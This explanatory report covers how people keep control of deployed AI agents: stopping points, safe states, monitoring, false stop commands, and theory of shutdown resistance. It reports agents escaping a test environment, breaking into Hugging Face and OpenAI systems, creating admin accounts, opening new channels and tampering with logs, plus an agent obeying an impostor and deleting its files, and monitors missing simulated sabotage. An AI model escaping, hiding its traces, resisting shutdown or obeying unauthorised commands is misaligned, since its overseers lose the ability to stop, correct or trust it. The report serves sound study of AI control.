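# Keeping control of deployed AI agents: shutdown, resources, law, permissions and persuasion

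## What does it mean to keep control of a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, using tools such as web browsers, email and payment accounts. For example, an agent can book a flight, rather than only explain how to book one as a chatbot would. Businesses and private users use agents for software, customer service, purchasing and travel, where the agents place real orders, send messages and make payments. People therefore need a way to stop or correct an agent when its work goes wrong. They can switch it off, withdraw its computing power or money, use the law against whoever is responsible for it, restrict what it can do, or restrict how it influences people.

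Agents differ from other AI products by degree. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act towards a goal on a user's behalf. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, draws no clear line between the two. It grades a system on how complex its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how much it gets done without supervision. At the low end of that last scale, a tool only proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. At the high end, an agent runs continuously and a person can at most override it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the halting of machines, places the hardest problems of stopping at this high end.

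### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is made up of parts that usually belong to several companies. The model is the trained system that produces the output. The agent program is ordinary software that runs the model, carries out the instructions in its output and has access to accounts.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes how the program and the model interact. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as an email's recipient and text. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own". The program runs the operation and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a request.

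Web search and a few other tools are exceptions to the division of labour, because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. Several rounds of searching can pass before the developer's program receives anything. The model still only emits requests, but the company that supplies it also runs part of the agent program. A business that planned to check every request before execution will see these requests only afterwards.

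Separating the model from the program shows where a halt can take effect. Perez points out that even if a model's output amounts to resisting its own shutdown, it accomplishes nothing until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so someone can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. But the program is built to execute the model's requests, including harmful ones, so a program with wide permissions turns a bad output into a bad action without malfunctioning. "The program" is also often several programs, with connectors and outside services between the model and the final effect.

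Access depends on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account or service. Kolt gives the example of an agent that supplies a user's credentials to complete a financial transaction. He also lists memory among an agent's usual parts, meaning external storage, such as a database, from which the agent retrieves what it needs for a task. So much of a working agent is outside the model.

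People and firms supply and run these parts. The provider is the company that supplies the model, usually from its own servers. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. Shavit and colleagues distinguish more roles: the model's developer, the firm that builds and operates the system around it, the user who sets the goal, and the compute provider that operates the chips. One company may fill several of these roles. They imagine a user, nowhere near Japan, who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Four parties could have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others: the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the operator could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline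 could have insisted on a human's consent.

### An example: the online shop

Suppose a woman sells printed mugs online and deploys an agent to run the shop. The agent program runs on a server she rents by the month from a hosting company. It calls a hosted model, one that the provider runs on its own machines and bills by use. The program holds the password to the shop's email account and a key to a payment account with 300 dollars in it. The agent uses these to answer customers, order stock, change prices and pay suppliers.

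A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The program passes the email to the model, and the model's reply contains a request to refund 18 dollars. The program uses the key, the payment company moves the money, and 282 dollars remain. The owner, the hosting company, the model's provider, the email company and the payment company were all involved, and any of them could have prevented part of this. None of the four companies sees the whole sequence. The payment company, for instance, receives a valid instruction with a valid key, which looks the same whether a person or a model chose the amount.

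The owner depends on the others, and their decisions can suddenly disrupt her agent. On June 12, 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, had been on public release for three days. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. A shop whose program called that model would have lost access to it for more than two weeks, even though the owner had not chosen this and her agent had not malfunctioned.

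### Controllability

Controllability is the degree to which people can stop, override, redirect or constrain a deployed agent when they choose to. The wording follows Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, who require that a system respond reliably to explicit control signals at runtime and keep its ordinary usefulness when nobody is sending any. In the shop the four verbs come to this:

- **Interrupt.** The owner calls a halt halfway through a restocking run, and no further orders go out.
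- **Override.** A customer demands 90 dollars and the model's plan is to pay; the owner's refusal prevails.
- **Redirect.** The owner moves the agent from clearing old stock to answering complaints, and the clearance sale ends.
- **Constrain.** From noon onwards the agent can pay three named suppliers and nobody else.

"At runtime" means while the agent is working, rather than months later through retraining. The usefulness condition rules out the trivial solution of an agent that freezes at every step, which would satisfy any stop order but do no useful work.

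Li and colleagues break control down into five requirements. *Authority* is a fixed ranking of whose instructions take priority, so that the owner's restriction overrides a customer's request. *Interruptibility* means that a halted activity does not continue through another tool or through a second agent to which the first has passed the work; a refusal in the model's next message is not enough. *Runtime enforceability* means that something in the running system blocks a forbidden action, whereas training would only make it less likely. *Persistence* means that a restriction set on Monday still applies on Thursday, after hundreds of intervening emails. *Auditability* means that the system keeps logs from which people can later work out what happened.

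An agent that is very easy to stop can still be outside its owner's control, because it may also yield to people who have no authority over it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Engineers had a definition of controllability before agents of this kind were common. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, describes it as the property that lets a controller, either an authorised human or another external agent, intervene in a system's functioning. The system must accept and execute the controller's instructions, and it must also show the controller what state it is in. The second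 requirement is easy to forget when people discuss stop buttons. If the shop's agent has sent a false discount offer to 400 customers and the owner cannot see it, she has no reason to press the stop button, even though it works.

A stop should end in a safe state, which the same ISO/IEC specification defines as one without unwanted consequences or loss of control. For an agent, that means it causes no further harm and people can inspect or restart it. The specification defines a system as "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. ISO/IEC list interrupted communication among the causes, so an agent can be out of control without resisting its operators, for example if its network connection drops while it is in an unsafe state.

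Speed makes both conditions harder to meet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, meaningful oversight requires people to monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary. This is difficult when agents are numerous and act faster than people can follow. The paper adds that kill switches and rollbacks may not always work, particularly where an action is irreversible. An owner who reads the shop's log each evening can control the next day's refunds but can do very little about those already issued.

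Control is therefore a matter of degree, and it always belongs to someone in particular. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes both points and describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that can fail at any of the three steps. One person may have control while another has lost it, and someone who loses control at a low level may still have it at a higher one. For example, the mug seller may be unable to recall a refund already on its way but still be able to close the shop.

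Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over the AI system is only one possible means to that. On this view, a shop owner who can halt her agent at any second but no longer knows how to run the shop without it has lost something important, and they are right that a stop button does not give it back to her. Still, whether people can govern the agent itself is a narrower question with more definite answers, and it is the one that shutdown, permissions and this report's other topics address.

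### The difference from alignment

Most work on AI safety has gone into alignment, which means training a model so that its behaviour follows human preferences and safety rules. Alignment concerns what an agent tends to do unprompted, while controllability concerns how it responds when somebody with authority steps in. A shop agent that writes misleading discount offers is not aligned, but it is controllable if it stops when the owner tells it to.

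Researchers disagree about how far alignment ensures control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developer's intentions stays controllable, but that alignment isn't necessary for control because adequate safety measures might contain an unaligned system. Li and colleagues argue that an aligned model can still fail to obey a stop signal, and they report tests in which agents often continued despite an explicit restriction.

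Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "aligned". Uuk and colleagues mean a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend. Developers presumably intend it to stop on command, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition. Li and colleagues mean the models that companies actually train, which behave well in ordinary use but less predictably under pressure. Even if every failure to yield is a shortfall in alignment that better training may fix, nobody can yet confirm from outside that a given model has reached the ideal. The owner most needs her means of control when training has failed, and a safeguard that works only if the model is well-behaved won't help her then.

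Control also depends on whose intentions count. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, but the mug seller is not the developer. If she wants to send a kind of sales message that the provider has trained its model to refuse, the provider's control over the model limits hers.

### Five forms of control

The means of control differ in what they act on, who holds them and how quickly they take effect. The speeds below are rough estimates for an agent like the shop's.

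| Form of control | What people act on | Who holds the means | How fast it works | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The agent program, the model's replies, or the servers | Deployer, provider, hosting company | Seconds to minutes after the order | No, if someone cuts the agent off from outside; yes, if they only tell it to stop |
| Withdrawal of resources | Compute and money | Provider, hosting company, payment company, bank | At once for a closed account; slowly while prepaid server time or other funds last | No |
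| Legal sanction | The people and companies behind the agent | Courts, regulators, prosecutors | Hours or days for an emergency order; months or years for a judgment | No, but people must obey |
| Limits on action | Credentials, tools, spending caps, approval steps | Deployer, and the services the agent uses | Already in force when the agent acts | No, if software enforces the limit; yes, if it is only a written instruction |
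| Limits on persuasion | The agent's messages, and the people who read them | Provider, deployer, messaging platforms, lawmakers | Before sending, for a filter; too late once someone has acted on the message | Partly: training shapes what the model writes, while filters work from outside |

The last column separates instructions from controls. The owner can write "never spend more than 50 dollars" in the text that the program sends to the model with every task, and she can also set a 50-dollar cap at the payment company. The instruction works only if the model follows it, while the cap holds regardless, as long as the agent cannot change it. Perez describes such an instruction as one more consideration for the model to weigh, and concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

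Unlike the other means of control, legal sanctions reach an agent only through somebody else. Kolt finds it unclear how a financial penalty could be imposed on an AI agent, and he quotes the leading American restatement of agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A court can order the mug seller to pay damages or shut down her agent, but it depends on her, or on one of the companies she rents from, to carry out the order.

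Limits on persuasion are also unusual because persuasion works through other people's decisions. A payment company can block a refund, but when an email persuades a supplier to extend credit, the supplier acts with his own credentials. Freezing the 300 dollars would not affect that arrangement or disable the email account.

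## Where can a running agent be stopped, and what does each stop leave behind?

An agent's parts run on several companies' machines, so anyone who wants to stop the agent has to choose where to act. Perez identifies six places where a halt can take effect, from the model's output down to the electricity supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not give the order in which to shut them down.

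| Stopping point | Who usually controls it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Provider | New replies, and so new requests to use tools | Requests the program has already received |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's use of that tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or hosting company | The program | The model, for everyone else who uses it; any copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
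| The model's servers | Provider | Answers to every program that calls those servers | The program, with tool requests already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computing on the chips in question | Work on chips already sold, because export controls govern who may acquire chips and not how they operate |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Every machine on that supply | Machines elsewhere, and everything the agent has already done outside; logs may be damaged |

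At two o'clock one afternoon, the mug seller discovers that her agent has misread a supplier's price list. It has paid $120 of the shop's remaining $282 for mugs she cannot sell, and placed a second order for $90, which is still unpaid. The program has also sent 150 of 400 emails announcing the new range and is still sending the rest. At six, an online scheduling service will prompt it to order more stock.

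If the provider stops answering requests from her account, the agent makes no new plans. But the model's last reply already contained the request to send the emails, so the program sends the other 250 without calling the model again. If she revokes the payment key instead, the second order stays unpaid and the emails still go out. The program reports the failed payment to the model, and the next reply may be a request to send an email asking the supplier for credit.

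Shutting down the rented server is the most effective single stop here, because it ends both the ordering and the emails. She or the hosting company can do it. The scheduling service keeps running, though, so if the server is back up by six, the program will receive its instruction as planned.

The remaining stopping points are too drastic for a wrong mug order or out of her reach. The provider could switch off the servers that run the model, but its other customers would lose them too, and the shop's program would keep running, as it did when the provider refused only her account. Nobody in this story can act on the processors. Cutting the power to the building that houses her server would stop the program but probably not the model's servers in some other data centre, and it might corrupt the logs she needs.

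None of these stops recovers the 120 dollars, recalls the 150 emails or removes the second order from the supplier's system. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping. The owner has to phone the supplier and write to her customers to reverse them, and she depends on their goodwill. Perez would have the law require a delay before certain actions become final, such as holding a transfer before it settles, so that they can still be stopped.

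Companies have begun to sell tools for stopping agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft business. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, so the mug seller could end a restocking run without closing the shop. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue, and the company says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials doesn't cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted, and the product can presumably block only the credentials it has on record.

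### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Engineers and regulators solved parts of this problem for older machines, and Perez compares three of them.

An escalator's emergency button is one of the simplest kinds of stop. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. It can still fail because nobody presses it, or because someone presses it needlessly, which can throw riders off their feet. Before dawn on February 27, 2026, an escalator at a subway station near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its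 buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. As a backup, automatic equipment uses valves to move the process to a predefined safe state when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also triggers this move. The equipment also needs protection from tampering. In 2017 investigators found malicious software built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

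A train that stops on a railway stands in the path of the next one, so its crew has to warn approaching trains. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway instructed its guards to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail, which went off under the wheels of an approaching train. The driver had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Today, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out safely.

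A stop also has to be visible to the people who asked for it. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

An agent can pose all of these problems at once. Someone has to notice the trouble and take steps in an order that does no further damage, and several companies may have to act together. Unlike an escalator or a train, an agent may also resist being shut down.

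### What a safe state requires

The EU's AI Act requires that stopping a high-risk system leave it in a safe state but, as Perez points out, the Act does not define "safe state" or explain how to reach one.

The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster shows how a stopped machine can remain dangerous. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With the engine no longer maintaining the air pressure, the brakes gradually lost their hold, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing forty-seven people.

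A stopped agent also needs to be kept from restarting. Server software often restarts a program automatically after a failure, so an owner who has only ended the program may find it running again minutes later. For the mug shop, a safe state means that the program is off and will not restart, that its keys no longer work, and that no supplier or outside service is about to act on an instruction the agent left behind. Half-finished jobs also need attention. If the agent were stopped after cancelling the shop's usual mug order but before placing a cheaper one, the shop would have no mugs on the way.

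The order of the steps matters because one step can destroy what another needs. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed specifies an order for stopping an AI system. For the shop, a sensible order begins with the payment key, since lost money is hard to recover, and moves on to the email password, which ends the mailing. The owner then copies the logs before shutting down the server, because deleting the server first might lose the list of customers who had received the email. Next she cancels the six o'clock task and calls the supplier while the second order is still unpaid. If the agent were instead deleting the shop's files, she should switch off the server at once and accept the loss of any unsaved records.

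People need those records to repair the damage and to decide whether the agent can go back to work. The shop's owner needs the messages and payments, the model's replies that led to them, and the instructions and permissions in force at the time. For powerful models, a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require companies to preserve the trained model and its operating data when they receive an order to stop. Perez adds that essential records belong somewhere the agent cannot reach, because an agent with access could alter or delete them before anyone stops it. An institution therefore needs offline copies and staff who test that they can restore them.

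### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents compromised parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences, without knowing whose agents they were, as Perez notes. It announced the intrusion on July 16.

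OpenAI did not know either. The day after the announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach affected its own data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. They found the connection to the breach on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began and four days after the announcement. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

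Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems without anyone's permission, but it could not stop the agents themselves. They kept running at OpenAI, where they broke into parts of the company's research systems.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On June 27 an alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, and OpenAI records that the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4 the company took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI had the technical means to halt the tests throughout, so the failure was in deciding to use them. Perez cites a similar pattern in aviation, where pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches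 even though the rules require them to do so.

Responders had more to do after halting the runs. On July 20 they blocked the test from launching again and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 they had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on July 29, ten days after the alert, they found one more version in light use and shut that down too. The material the agents left behind was also a danger. On July 19, agents running a different model had found access material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator rights.

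The incident also led Perez to add a seventh possible stopping point, the channel a group of agents uses to communicate. OpenAI's rebuild in early July happened to wipe the agents' messages, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand how important the messages were, and the agents had a new channel by July 8.

Saved records helped OpenAI identify its own agents. Responders found the Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Such records might not always be intact, because OpenAI also found that models in these tests had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs.

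### Company emergency procedures

OpenAI has since changed its rules for stopping runs. Monitoring software now reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, and pages researchers and security engineers when it detects misaligned or dangerous actions. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

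On June 27 the staff let the test continue because they did not think they had a reason to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would need a reason to let it continue if the alert ranked among the most severe. It is unclear whether the June 27 alert would have. Thirty minutes is far shorter than the delay on July 19, but an agent can send hundreds of emails in a few minutes, which is the argument for automatic shutdown. The argument against it is that a false alarm would halt useful work before anyone could catch the mistake.

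All of this depends on the alert. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident. This monitoring also requires models to keep writing out their reasoning readably, and Perez reports that researchers consider this opportunity fragile.

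Anthropic's monitoring system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert staff, but it missed many simulated attacks in the company's tests. According to Axios, Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether monitors notice sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests in which the monitor faced 40 specially designed simulated attacks ten times each. It caught 8 of them every time and 20 of them never. Those 20 would not have triggered an emergency procedure that begins with an alert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separately spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which have been fixed.

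The developers' formal safety policies contain even less about stopping. Perez read those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold new models, but no provision for halting one already running. Microsoft came closer in a 2022 standard by asking developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs.

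### False stop commands

If an agent stops for anyone who asks, a stranger can sabotage it by telling it to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes the agent mentioned earlier that obeyed an impostor. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used and attacked agents that had file access, long-term memory, and accounts for email and the chat service Discord. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. In the conversation where the agent had already refused this researcher's requests, it detected that the account was the same and refused again. In a new private conversation, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the impostor because of the name and tone.

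The agent then deleted files, including its memory and settings. According to the paper's summary of the case, it also complied with an order to shut down, although a caption describes it only as beginning to prepare the shutdown. An impostor with the same power over the mug seller's agent could close her shop on its busiest day and delete the records she needed to reopen it.

*Agents of Chaos* suggests giving the agent its owner's account number, which stays the same when the display name changes. This would help on Discord but is much harder for an agent that works across many services, some of which may offer no stable way to identify a person. It also leaves the checking to the model. Perez wants a mechanism outside the agent to verify who sent the command, confirm that this person may order this particular stop, and then carry it out. The agent then can't be talked into a false stop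 or refuse a valid one. The mug seller may already have something close to this, because she can log in to her hosting company with a password and a code from her phone and switch the server off there, without the command passing through the model.

False commands can also come from other agents. In another of the Discord tests, a researcher altered a rules document that one agent relied on, and that agent then emailed a second agent to try to make it shut down. Orders to resume need the same check as orders to stop. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

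Strict checks on who can stop an agent may block the person who sees the danger. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and doesn't understand the system. He proposes that any physical equipment an agent controls should have a clearly marked manual switch that anyone present can use to bring it to a safe stop. That suits an oven, because a needless stop only spoils a dinner. An online shop's stop control has to require a login, because otherwise any prankster or competitor on the internet could use it.

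## Will an agent allow itself to be switched off?

The mug seller can cut her agent off from outside, whatever the model writes. But often she will just tell it to stop, which works only if the agent obeys. A capable agent might also interfere with the outside controls before she uses them. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by which an agent prevents or delays its own shutdown. Theorists have worked out when a rational agent would resist and how to design one that wouldn't. Experimenters have interrupted real models to see what they do.

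### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent can't finish its task once it is off, so staying on helps with almost any task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that an agent need not value survival for its own sake, since surviving helps it reach many different goals. If the shop's agent had the single goal of selling 200 old mugs by Friday, a shutdown on Wednesday would stop it from reaching that goal, so it would have a reason to avoid the shutdown.

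Two mathematical results are attempts to make precise the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into a permanent off state. The agent has further choices only in the rooms. It can achieve most of its possible goals better somewhere in the rooms, so most of them give it a reason to avoid the off state.

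Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a trained agent in a situation its training didn't cover. The agent has learned a reward function, which is a rule that scores each state of the world. If switching off is best under that function, swapping the score of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function under which staying on is best, because the agent can collect the high score repeatedly. This holds at least for an agent that values future rewards nearly as much as present ones. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that doesn't. If training is equally likely to produce either, the agent has at most an even chance of accepting shutdown, and the chance falls with each further state it could revisit.

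In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that a model is equally likely to honour or ignore an unfamiliar stop request, because models carry over what they have learned to new cases. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone too. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour stop requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one. He also objects to treating an agent as if it had only one goal. An agent that gives weight to what people want has a reason to stop when they ask, and the general argument can't show how strong that reason is compared with the agent's reason to continue the task.

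Thorstad argues against the claim that people would struggle to stop an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. He doesn't expect anyone to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Even that resistance is a serious problem for a shop owner trying to stop an agent's runaway mailing.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has an incentive to keep its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

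Suppose the shop's agent is considering a bulk order. It estimates a 0.6 chance that the order is worth +10 to the owner and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off gives 0. If it waits for the owner to decide and she always judges correctly, she approves the good order and blocks the bad one, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

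The same holds for any beliefs about U. If the owner judges perfectly, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], the average of U after replacing every negative value with zero. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the better of acting at once and switching off. It is strictly greater whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the owner's decision gives the agent information it lacked, and waiting carries no penalty in this model.

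Real owners make mistakes. If the owner judges correctly with probability p, she approves the good order with probability p and the bad one with probability 1 − p. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10p − 0.4 × 20(1 − p) = 14p − 8, which is above zero only if p exceeds about 0.57. If the owner is less reliable than that, the agent should switch itself off, which loses some business but does no harm.

A more confident agent behaves worse. The table repeats the calculation with the same two outcomes and different beliefs.

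| Agent's estimate that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is the best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 14p − 8 | p is above 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 11p − 2 | p is above 0.82 |
| 1 | 10 | 10p | never; it only ties if p = 1 |

If the agent's confidence is 0.9, it places the order without asking an owner who is right four times out of five, because she isn't reliable enough. At 1, it has no reason to wait for anyone who could be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last result, and it is the main objection to relying on the game for safety, because it means the agent defers only while it has doubts. Sometimes confidence is justified. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is confident and mistaken will also act without asking, even though that is when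 its owner most needs the switch to work.

Designers can accidentally make an agent too confident. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations of a robot that learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred to the person, but the version that used a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, never did. The paper also criticises the usual way of collecting training data, in which people must pick the better of two answers even if they cannot compare them. Their choices then look inconsistent, and an agent that learns from them has less reason to trust human judgment.

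Other extensions of the off-switch game give no simple rule for making an agent defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) generalised the game to any beliefs and any degree of human irrationality, but Benavoli and colleagues find its irrational human unrealistic because she picks whatever is worst for her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the agent each know things the other does not. Giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less, so a better-informed owner might find her agent less willing to defer.

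The game also assumes that the agent maximises an estimate of its owner's interests. Companies don't build language models that way, so the game is more useful as a design target than as a prediction.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent that keeps learning from rewards while it works may also learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

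"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary override of an agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning rates each action by the best action that could follow it, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually followed, forced or not, so it learns to avoid interruptions unless its designers change the formula.

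The proof assumes that the agent has the right reward function, but people often want to stop an agent because its reward function is wrong. It also guarantees good behaviour only in the limit, after unlimited exploration. To explore enough, the agent must sometimes ignore the button early in its training, so it might not stop in an emergency. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the definition does not extend naturally to groups of agents, which can also learn from one another's interruptions. A language model can also react to a shutdown without ever having been interrupted, for example after reading in an email that one is coming.

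### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets three requirements for an agent with a shutdown button: it shuts down when someone presses the button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise does its work competently. His theorems suggest that these requirements are hard to combine. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise them, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

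The first step makes several assumptions about consistent choice, for example that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A more contested assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason not to defy them.

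Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this training would be necessary only if the agent were otherwise indifferent to human wishes, and the theorems don't show that it would be. The disagreement is therefore about what training produces, which we can learn more about from experiments than from theorems.

Thornley's own remedy is to give the agent no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that it gains nothing by delaying a shutdown. It still prefers to achieve more within a run of any given length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in a game where they collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded the agents for choosing evenly between the available lengths. They came close to the maximum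 score for both neutrality and usefulness.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a game yields 1 coin if it ends after two moves and 100 if it lasts five. An ordinary agent would extend the game and take the 100. A neutral agent extends it only half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It would still score as perfectly useful on the measure Cullen and colleagues use, because that measure compares the agent only with the best result possible in the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not usefulness in the everyday sense. The shop's agent might choose at random whether to work the extra hour needed to make a sale.

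### Ranking the stop order above the task

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop order absolute priority. A bonus for obeying whichever order is in force, whether to run or to stop, would be simpler, but the value of finishing tasks could outweigh it. If the bonus is 1,000 and each finished task is worth 1, the agent does better by resisting once more than 1,000 tasks are at stake. An infinite bonus would make the agent's total reward infinite whether its work was good or poor, so the agent could no longer tell the two apart.

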